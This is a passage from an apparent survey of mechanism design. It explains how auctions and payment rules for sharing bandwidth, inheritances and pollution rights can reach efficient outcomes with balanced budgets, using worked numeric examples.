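This is the pivot payment that would result if every user had reported the curve b_i·ln x. In the example, the five users send their true values of a and pay 0.97, 1.90, 2.76, 3.57 and 6.93 euros. Users whose curves have a different shape send the number that gives the right slope at their final share, much as people approximate their values with a quadratic under the Groves–Ledyard rule. Whatever the messages, one more unit costs every user B divided by the capacity, so the users stop adjusting when one more unit is worth the same to all of them.

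The payments total 16.14 euros. Other formulas in Yang and Hajek's family lead to the same shares but collect anything between 0 and 20 euros. One of them would exactly cover the cost of running the link, but the organiser would have to know the users' values to pick it.

The rule may also have inefficient equilibria. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, would each pay at most 5 euros for a first unit, and Ben, who values capacity less than Ana does, sends the number 60. One more unit then costs Ana 6 euros, so she sends 0. Ben gets the whole link and pays nothing, because his payment depends on what others ask for. Yang and Hajek call this a bluff. It works only if at most one user has an unlimited marginal value for the first sliver of capacity, so nobody can bluff in the five-user example. They also show that if everyone starts with a positive number and adjusts it continuously in the profitable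 direction, a version of their rule always reaches an efficient equilibrium.

### Bidding a quantity and a price

*Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction* (Lazar and Semret, 1998) presents an auction for bandwidth in which users bid a quantity and a price per unit. The organiser serves the highest prices first. Each user pays what the others had bid for the capacity they lose because of that user's presence.

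For a given quantity, users can do almost no better than bid what one more unit is worth to them. The right quantity depends on the others' bids, so users still have to adjust it. Lazar and Semret suggest charging a small fee ε for each bid, so that people stop bidding when they can gain no more than that. If bids are truthful when this happens, the group loses at most

4Q·√(εκ)

of value, where Q is the capacity and κ limits how quickly anyone's value for one more unit falls. (This assumes that no share is too small.) A higher fee ends the bidding sooner but allows a larger loss. In simulations with up to 96 bidders, users bid about 12 times each on average, and the total number of bids grew roughly as the square of the number of users.

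If the five users ask for exactly their efficient shares at 2 euros a unit, nobody takes anything that another user has bid for, so they pay only the seller's reserve price. With a reserve price of 10 cents, the auction collects 1 euro. Lazar and Semret's efficiency result does not cover equilibria with untruthful bids.

### Demands, prices and three charges

The scheme by Sinha and Anastasopoulos asks each user for a demand y_i and a price p_i for each link on the user's route. If the demands fit within the links' capacities, users get what they asked for; otherwise the organiser scales the demands back until they fit. Demands of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 add up to twice the capacity of the example link, so each user gets half of what they asked for. (Strictly, the organiser scales demands towards a fixed point just above zero, and each user must ask for at least a tiny amount.) With several links,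 the one that runs out first determines the scaling.

The scheme relies on a standard result about optimisation. When values are concave, shares are efficient if and only if some set of prices meets these conditions:

- The shares fit within every link's capacity.
- No price is negative.
- A link with spare capacity has a price of zero.
- One more unit is worth as much to each user as the prices along the user's route add up to.

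Scaling ensures that the shares fit, and users may not name negative prices. The payments have to bring about the rest. For a single link with capacity c, user i pays

t_i = p̄·x_i + (p_i − p̄)² + η·p̄·p_i·(c − X)²,

where x_i is the user's share, X is the sum of all the shares, p̄ is the average price that the other users name, and η is a positive number that the organiser fixes in advance. The three terms are the payment for capacity, the fine for naming a different price and the charge for spare capacity.

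The proof that every Nash equilibrium is efficient uses the fact that no user can gain by changing only her own choices. If the users name different prices, someone names more than the average of the others. By lowering her price to that average, she gets the same share and avoids the fine, and the charge for spare capacity cannot rise. Everyone therefore names the same price p at an equilibrium.

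Next, suppose that p is positive but s units are spare. A user who names a price δ lower pays a fine of δ² and saves η·p·s²·δ. This is profitable if δ is small enough, so at an equilibrium either the link is full or its price is zero.

The fines and the charges for spare capacity are then zero, and users pay p per unit. A user can always get a larger share by asking for more, even when the organiser is scaling demands back, because part of the increase comes from the other users' shares. Each user therefore adjusts their demand until one more unit is worth exactly p to them, and all the conditions for efficiency hold.

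An equilibrium always exists under the scheme's assumptions. If everyone names the efficient price and asks for the efficient share, nobody would do better with another share at that price, and naming another price can only add a fine. Nobody is worse off for taking part, since anyone could have bought almost nothing and paid almost nothing.

### Returning the payments

In the example, everyone names a price of 2 and the payments total 20 euros. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, point out that a network operator who owned the link could keep this money, but users who own it together want it back.

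User i's charge for capacity depends on the prices that the others name, so each charge contains products y_j·p_k of one user's demand and another user's price. The rebate in the general scheme returns each product to the users who sent neither of the two numbers. For n users, i's rebate is

the sum of y_j·p_k over all j and k other than i and each other, divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).

With equal prices, the rebate comes to a quarter of what the other four users pay.

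| User | Share | Charge | Rebate | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4.50 | −2.50 |
| Carla | 1.5 | 3 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Dora | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Emil | 5 | 10 | 2.50 | 7.50 |

The net payments add up to zero only because the demands fit within the capacity. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the users to name a price of 2 and ask for twice as much, since the organiser then scales their demands back to the same shares. The charges still total 20 euros, but the rebates depend on the demands and double to 40, which leaves a deficit of 20. Basing the rebates on the actual shares would not solve this, because scaling makes each share depend on everybody's demand, so users could raise their own rebates by asking for more.

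A longer rebate also returns the fines and the charges for spare capacity. Suppose the demands are efficient, but Emil names a price of 5 while the others name 2. The fines then total 11.25 euros, and Emil pays 9 of that. The others get back about 2.81 euros each, and Emil gets nothing back because all the disagreement involves him.

The charge for spare capacity is harder to return. When multiplied out, it contains products of two prices and two demands, which can come from four different users. Only a fifth user can receive such an amount without being able to influence it, so every link needs at least five users. The rebates for this charge sum to zero at equilibrium, but one user's rebate may be negative, so Sinha and Anastasopoulos keep η small so that everyone still gains by taking part. In early rounds, when users are still finding the right price, demands are likely to exceed capacity,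 and even the longer rebate does not balance the payments then.

### Prices that only fall

The scheme always produces shares that fit the link's capacity, but users may not reach its equilibrium. Suppose everyone names a price of 1.90 instead of 2. At that price the five users want a total of 10.53 units, which is more than the link can carry. Each asks for more to get a larger part of the capacity, and if they keep replying to one another's last demands, the demands grow without limit. Nobody raises the price, because users pay the price that the others name and would owe a fine for naming a higher one. If the price starts too high, the charge for spare capacity gives them a reason to lower it.

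Sinha and Anastasopoulos's defence of using Nash equilibrium depends on repeated play converging to it. In 2013 they had called this defence weak and described the use of Nash equilibrium as a "serious problem in this entire line of research".

Sinha and Anastasopoulos's later paper, *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2018), begins with the adjustment process and drops the assumption that everyone can see all the messages. Users see only their neighbours' messages, in a network where information can get from anyone to anyone else. Each user sends a demand and a list of estimates of everybody's demands. If Ana is connected only to Ben, she copies his estimate of Carla's demand and pays the squared error if she copies it wrongly. Estimates of distant users' demands therefore travel through the network one step at a time.

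A user's share is an equal part of the capacity, plus the user's own demand, minus the average of the others' demands as the neighbours estimate them. The price also comes from the neighbours' estimates, and it rises and falls with total demand. Users pay this price for each unit they get above an equal part and receive it for each unit below. For the efficient shares in the example and a price of 2, the payments would be −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6 euros.

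Each copy is slightly smaller than the original, and the organiser corrects for this when calculating shares and prices. With suitable settings, the best-reply map is a contraction, which means that many learning processes converge to the single equilibrium. The organiser has to know limits on how quickly the value of each further unit falls, and these limits exclude value functions such as a·ln x.

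In simulations with 31 users, the messages approached the equilibrium at an exponential rate. They converged faster in a random network with many connections than in a tree, where information has to pass through more people. They also converged faster when users gave the most weight to recent messages than when users replied to the average of the last ten rounds.

The guarantee requires each of the 31 users to send 32 numbers, and the payments balance only at the equilibrium. If Emil raises his demand by one unit before his neighbours have updated their estimates, his share rises by one and nobody else's falls, so the total allocated may exceed what the link can carry. Sinha and Anastasopoulos leave the problem of balancing payments for every possible set of messages to future work.

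### Effects that reach only some users

In a mobile network, a base station's signal to one phone can interfere with other phones nearby but fade before it reaches phones further away. In *Local public good provisioning in networks*, Sharma and Teneketzis (2012) designed payments for such cases that sum to zero whatever messages people send. The people whom a signal affects each propose a strength and a price, and the organiser uses the average of the proposed strengths. These people form a ring, as under Walker's rule for public goods, and each person's price per unit is the next person's proposed price minus that of the person after.

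Suppose the signal to Ana's phone also reaches Ben and Carla. At a strength of 4, one more unit is worth 3 to Ana and costs Ben 1 and Carla 2. If all three propose a strength of 4 and name prices of 1, 3 and 0 respectively, the result is a Nash equilibrium in which Ana pays 12, Ben receives 4 and Carla receives 8.

Each person also pays a fine equal to their own named price times the squared gap between their proposal and the next person's. The fine goes to the person before them in the ring, so the payments always balance. People whose proposals differ from the next person's can avoid the fine by naming a price of zero, and at an equilibrium all the fines are zero. Sharma and Teneketzis prove that every equilibrium is efficient and leaves nobody worse off for taking part, provided at least three people are within reach of each signal.

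Before users reach equilibrium, one user can be fined because of another's proposal. If Carla proposes 10 instead of 4, the strength rises to 6. Ben's proposal is now 6 below hers and he named a price of 3, so he owes Ana a fine of 108, while Carla receives 12. If Carla proposes −20, the average strength is −4, which no base station can deliver. Sharma and Teneketzis leave open how users would find the equilibrium.

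### A Groves–Ledyard rule for a fixed amount

Researchers in the Russian control tradition have adapted the Groves–Ledyard tax to the division of a fixed resource. A rule of this type can work as follows. Each of n users sends a number m_i and receives

x_i = c/n + m_i − (the average of all the numbers).

The shares always add up to the capacity c. Write μ_i for the average of the others' numbers. User i pays

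t_i = γ(μ_i − c/n)(x_i − c/n) + (γ(n − 1)/(2n²))·(m_i − μ_i)² + h_i,

where h_i is γ/(2n(n − 1)(n − 2)) times the sum of the squared gaps between every two of the others' numbers. The payments sum to zero for all messages, provided that there are at least three users. At any messages, one more unit costs everybody the same, γ/n times the amount by which the numbers add up to more than c. At a Nash equilibrium it is therefore worth the same to all of them, and the shares are efficient.

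In the five-user example with γ = 1, the equilibrium numbers are 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 7, and the payments are −2.96, −1.75, −0.63, 0.42 and 4.92. Dora gets an equal share of the link but pays 0.42, so she would rather divide the link equally and pay nothing.

Here γ must be small enough for best replies to settle, whereas for the flower bed it had to be large enough. If everyone's value for one more unit falls at the same rate, γ must be less than 2(n − 1)/(n − 2) times that rate, or about 2.67 times for five users. A larger γ makes the price respond so strongly to other users' numbers that users overreact.

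This rule never allocates more than the link can carry, but it can give someone a negative amount. If Emil sends 20 and the others send 0, he gets 18 units and each of the others gets −2.

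## 1988 to 2026: Adding stages, or leaving the payment rule uncertain

In most of the rules so far, everyone sends a message at the same time. An organiser can instead have people move in turn, so that each sees what earlier movers have done. If people know one another's values, this can lead to an efficient decision with payments that always sum to zero, even in a group of two.

### One sets the prices, the next chooses

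Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*, describe a simple procedure of this kind. Suppose only Ana and Ben inherit the piano, which is worth 9 to her and 6 to him (in hundreds of euros). Ana sets a price for each outcome, and her prices must add up to zero. Ben then chooses an outcome and pays Ana its price, or receives money from her if the price is negative.

Ana does best to set a price of −3 for keeping the piano herself, meaning she pays Ben 3, and a price of 3 for letting him have it. Ben ends up with 3 either way. He lets her keep the piano, and she ends up with 6. If she offered him only 2, she would also have to charge him only 2 for the piano, and he would take it and end up with 4. Offering much more than 3 would only cost her money.

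Ben is indifferent between the outcomes at these prices. But if he were going to take the piano, Ana could offer him slightly more than 3 and end up with nearly 6 instead of 3. Her prices would not be her best choice, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The argument uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires everyone's choices to be best at every point the procedure might reach, including points nobody expects to reach. This rules out empty threats, so Ben cannot get 5 by threatening to take the piano if Ana offers less, because he would accept 3.10 once she had offered it.

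With three heirs, Ana sets prices for Ben, Ben sets prices for Carla, and Carla chooses. Carla then pays Ben, and Ben pays Ana. In equilibrium, Carla chooses the first row of this table.

| Who gets the piano | Ben pays Ana | Carla pays Ben | Ana ends up with | Ben ends up with | Carla ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2.33 | −0.33 | 6.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 3.67 | −0.33 | 3.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
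| Carla | −1.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2 | 0.33 |

Ben and Carla each end up with what a third of the piano is worth to them, and Ana gets the rest of the 9. To share the gain more evenly, Echenique and Núñez let people bid for the right to move first, and the others share the winning bid. Here the winning bid is 2.44, and the heirs end up with 4.22, 3.22 and 1.56.

When somebody deviates, money still passes only between neighbours in the chain. Suppose Ana offers Ben 1 if she gets the piano, asks him for 2 if he gets it, and offers him 1 if Carla gets it. Ben then arranges to get the piano himself. He pays Ana 2 and Carla 0.33, and ends up with 3.67. Ana ends up with 2 instead of 6.67, and the family loses 3 of value, but the payments still sum to zero.

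A spiteful choice by Carla is more worrying. At the equilibrium prices she loses nothing by taking the piano herself, but Ana then ends up 1.33 worse off than with no piano. Echenique and Núñez cite experiments in which second movers tended to be hostile. They prove that, with two people, the decision is still efficient even if the chooser picks, from the options that are nearly best for her, the one that hurts the other person most. The first mover only has to make the efficient option slightly more attractive to the chooser.

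Ana can also guarantee herself 3, the average she would get from drawing lots, with prices of −6, 3 and 3. Ben and Carla can protect themselves in the same way, because the prices they face add up to zero.

### Were the earlier rules unbalanced?

*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) presents two-stage compensation mechanisms for activities that affect other people. Echenique and Núñez contrast their own rule with these mechanisms, which they say do not balance the budget off equilibrium.

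Suppose Ana now practises the piano in the evenings. After x hours a week, a little more practice is worth 8 − x euros an hour to her and costs Ben x euros an hour in lost quiet, so four hours a week is efficient. In the first stage, Ana names the hourly rate Ben will receive in compensation, and Ben names the hourly rate Ana will pay. In the second, Ana decides how long to practise. She also pays a fine equal to the squared difference between the two rates.

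The fine makes Ana want to name the same rate as Ben. If both named 3, she would practise for five hours, and Ben would receive 3 euros for a last hour that cost him more than 4. He would then name a higher rate to make her stop sooner. If both named 5, he would name a lower one so that she practised longer. A rate of 4 is the only one that neither wants to change. Ana then practises for four hours and pays Ben 16 euros.

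Out of equilibrium, the payments may not balance. If Ana names 6 and Ben names 4, she pays 20 euros, including the fine, and he is due 24. If she names 3 instead, she pays 17 and he receives 12. The criticism is correct when there are only two people. But if Carla also belongs to the group, she can cover the missing 4 euros or keep the extra 5. Because she sends no message, this gives nobody a reason to lie. With three or more people, the payments can therefore balance whatever messages people send.

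The criticism would be wrong about the Groves–Ledyard rule, which already did this in 1977 by giving each fine to people outside the disagreement. Price and Choose improves on that rule in other ways. It works for two people, and it always selects one of the listed options, whereas that rule's quadratic tax can prescribe a flower bed of negative size.

Exact balance does not require stages either. In *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (2002), Duggan and Roberts designed a single-round rule for firms that know one another's profits. The regulator knows how much harm pollution does and can see what each firm emits.

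Suppose a dyer, a tanner and a brewer pollute a river, and one more unit of pollution costs the town as many euros as there are units already. After emitting q units itself, the dyer gains 9 − q euros from one more, the tanner 8 − q and the brewer 7 − q. The efficient amounts are 3, 2 and 1, because one more unit then costs the town 6 euros and is worth 6 euros to each firm.

Each firm buys an amount for itself and reports the amounts that the other two are buying. The tanner's three numbers determine the dyer's price, the brewer's determine the tanner's, and the dyer's determine the brewer's. Since no firm can influence its own price, each buys until one more unit is worth that price. A firm that misreports another's amount by one unit pays a fine of 1 to the third firm, so each firm does best to report accurately.

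| Payment | At equilibrium | If the tanner reports 5 for the dyer |
|---|---|---|
| Dyer pays brewer | 18 | 24 |
| Tanner pays dyer | 12 | 12 |
| Brewer pays tanner | 6 | 6 |
| Tanner's fine, paid to brewer | 0 | 2 |

The false report costs the dyer 6 and the tanner 2, and the brewer gains 8. The payments sum to zero in both columns, so the town receives nothing for the harm it suffers.

### Announce, challenge, choose

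Moore and Repullo (1988) proved in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that when there is at least one divisible private good, such as money, a mechanism with at most three stages can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes, not only efficient ones. The outcome the rule selects is then the mechanism's only equilibrium outcome.

Suppose Ben is restoring a piano for Ana. The piano will be worth either 9 or 3 to her and nothing to him. They want her to pay 8 if it is worth 9 and 2 if it is worth 3, so that Ben gains from good work. Both will know the value, but no court could check it.

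A single round of messages cannot guarantee this. If some messages form a Nash equilibrium in which Ana gets the piano for 2 when it is worth 3 to her, the same messages are still an equilibrium when it is worth 9, because the higher value makes none of her alternatives more attractive relative to getting the piano for 2.

A three-stage procedure on Moore and Repullo's pattern solves the problem:

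- Ana announces a value. If she says 9, she gets the piano and pays Ben 8.
- If she says 3, Ben can agree, and she gets the piano for 2. He can also challenge her.
- If he challenges, Ana owes a fine of 10 but may buy the piano for 6. If she buys it, Ben receives the fine as well as the price. If she refuses, Ben also owes a fine of 10, and both fines go to Carla.

After a challenge, Ana buys only if the piano is worth 9 to her. A challenge therefore brings Ben 16 if she has lied and costs him 10 if she has been honest, so he challenges only lies. Ana expects this and tells the truth. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium, and the payments balance in every case because Carla receives any money the other two forfeit.

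Moore and Repullo report a balanced mechanism for public projects with quasi-linear utility. People move one at a time, and the cost can be divided in any way. The mechanism needs less mutual knowledge than the other procedures here, because it is enough for each participant's preferences to be known to one other person. Their mechanisms for the general case are far less practical, and Moore and Repullo call the sets of possible messages "unconvincingly rich".

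### When Ben is only nearly sure

The three-stage procedure relies on Ben being certain of the value. Suppose his impression of it is wrong one time in a hundred. If Ana were always honest, a claim of 3 would convince Ben that the piano was worth 3, even if it had looked like 9 to him, so he would not challenge. But then Ana could claim 3 when the value was 9 and gain 6, so complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium, however rare Ben's mistakes are.

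If the two values are equally likely, one equilibrium stays close to the intended one. When the piano is worth 9, Ana lies less than 1 per cent of the time, and Ben challenges about 43 per cent of the claims that look false to him. In another, much worse equilibrium, Ana always says 9, because Ben would treat any claim of 3 as a lie and challenge it. She then pays 8 even when the piano is worth only 3 to her. This equilibrium did not exist when Ben was certain of the value, because he would not have challenged an honest claim.

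Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden (2009) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem* that in some cases reports do not approach the truth even as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. According to Echenique and Núñez, Aghion and colleagues proved more generally in 2012 that if a staged mechanism achieves something a single round of messages could not, a tiny amount of uncertainty can create an equilibrium with a bad outcome.

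Echenique and Núñez reply that the 2012 theorem covers mechanisms with a finite or countable number of possible messages, whereas Ana can set any prices she likes. However, they concede that their rule is meant to produce the kind of outcome that the theorem calls into question, and they leave open whether it has the same weakness.

In the piano example, a little doubt about Ben's value does little harm if Ana allows for it. Suppose she knows only that his value is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 7. An offer of 3 would nearly always fail, because Ben would rather take the piano and pay 3. Her best offer is 3.50, which he always accepts. The decision is still efficient, and her doubt costs her only 0.50.

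Duggan and Roberts defend their rule differently. A small change in the messages changes the payments only slightly, and the rule has a single equilibrium even if firms choose at random. They report a companion result that, under these conditions, small departures from full knowledge do not upset the equilibrium outcome. The firms must still know a great deal about one another.

### Leaving people unsure which rule applies

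In Odahara's scheme, people don't need to know anything about one another's values. Before the bidding, the organiser publishes several payment rules, each of which balances exactly, and a procedure for selecting one of them after the bids. The procedure does not depend on the bids, and nobody knows how likely it is to select each rule. It might depend, for example, on an outside event that neither the bidders nor the organiser can influence.

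Two rules are enough for the three heirs. Under both, everyone first makes the usual Vickrey payment. Ben and Carla then share the money equally under rule A, and Ana gets all of it under rule B.

| | Ana pays | Ben pays | Carla pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rule A | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case for each heir | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

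People who judge the auction by its worst case ignore the money they might get back. They compare bids as they would in Vickrey's auction, so honest bidding remains a dominant strategy, although it would not be one under either rule alone. Each rule divides the money by the heirs' names, regardless of who wins. If the piano were worth 12 to Ben, he would win and owe 9. Rule A would return half of this to him, but rule B would give it all to Ana, so in his worst case he would still pay the full 9, as in Vickrey's auction.

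The scheme fails if everyone knows the odds. If a fair coin selects the rule, for example, Ana expects to pay 3, and Ben and Carla each expect to receive 1.50. Averages of balanced payments always balance, so they cannot match Vickrey payments that sum to 6.

It also depends on extreme pessimism. Under rule A, Ben can still raise his share of Ana's payment by overbidding. A complete pessimist sees no advantage in this because his worst case is still 0, but anyone who thinks rule A has some chance of applying does. Odahara shows that exact balance is still possible if people put some weight on the best case, provided they give the worst case a weight of more than 1/n, which is a third for three heirs. The organiser has to adjust the payments to the exact weight, and they become enormous as it approaches 1/n.

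Partial information about the odds has a similar effect. Suppose the organiser uses three rules, each the worst for a different heir, and an auditor guarantees each rule a minimum chance of being used. A pessimistic heir assumes that all the remaining probability falls on the rule that is worst for them.

| Guaranteed chance of each rule | Payments under rule 1 | Payments under rule 2 | Payments under rule 3 |
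|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, −3, −3 | 3, 0, −3 | 3, −3, 0 |
| 1 in 6 | 8, −4, −4 | 2, 2, −4 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 4 in 15 | 14, −7, −7 | −1, 8, −7 | −1, −7, 8 |

In the second row, Ana gives rule 1 a chance of 2/3 and the other rules 1/6 each, and her average payment is 6, as in Vickrey's auction. In the last row, she may have to pay 14 for a piano worth 9 to her.

Suppose the organiser must return a surplus s to n people, and the guarantees leave a share ε of the probability open. Then some payment must be at least s/(nε), however many rules the organiser adds. If only 1 per cent is open, returning the three heirs' 600 euros requires somebody to pay or receive at least 20,000 euros under one of the rules.

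If every rule has some guaranteed chance of being used, somebody may also regret taking part. To prevent this, no rule may charge Ben or Carla anything, since they don't get the piano. Their payments must average zero, so each payment would have to be zero under every rule. Balance would then require Ana to pay zero, but her payments have to average 6.

Odahara considers the scheme suitable for one-off occasions, because people who use it repeatedly may learn the odds. If an outsider can keep the leftover money, Odahara considers ordinary rebates more robust.

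### How much the organiser must know

In Nakamura's approach, people again need to know nothing about one another, and honesty is a dominant strategy in the ordinary sense. Instead, the payments balance only if the organiser knows the largest total value S exactly or S is zero. This applies when people can refuse to take part and the decision may help or harm them by any amount.

The organiser announces a figure r for this total, gives each person a Groves payment equal to the others' value, and charges everyone (n − 1)r/n. If the reported total is smaller than this charge, nothing happens and nobody pays. For the heirs, r = 9 gives a charge of 6, the same flat charge that balanced their Groves payments before.

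The charge balances the payments at only one total value because each extra euro of that total raises each of the three heirs' payoffs by a euro.

| True total when the organiser announces 9 | Who gets the piano | Each heir ends up with | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 0 | Balanced |
| 7 | The keenest heir | 1 | 4 left over |
| 9 | The keenest heir | 3 | Balanced |
| 12 | The keenest heir | 6 | 6 missing |

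Nakamura proves that if there are at least two alternatives to doing nothing, any rule that meets all the requirements with this knowledge must divide the total gain equally.

Even if the figure is wrong, nobody is worse off than if they had refused to take part, and people still do best to be honest. An organiser who fears a deficit has a reason to announce a high figure, but if it is too high, the group gives up a worthwhile decision. Nakamura suggests that a mediator in a boundary dispute between two farmers could use land records and crop yields to put upper and lower limits on the total gain. With two people, the mediator can rule out a deficit if the upper limit is no more than twice the lower one.
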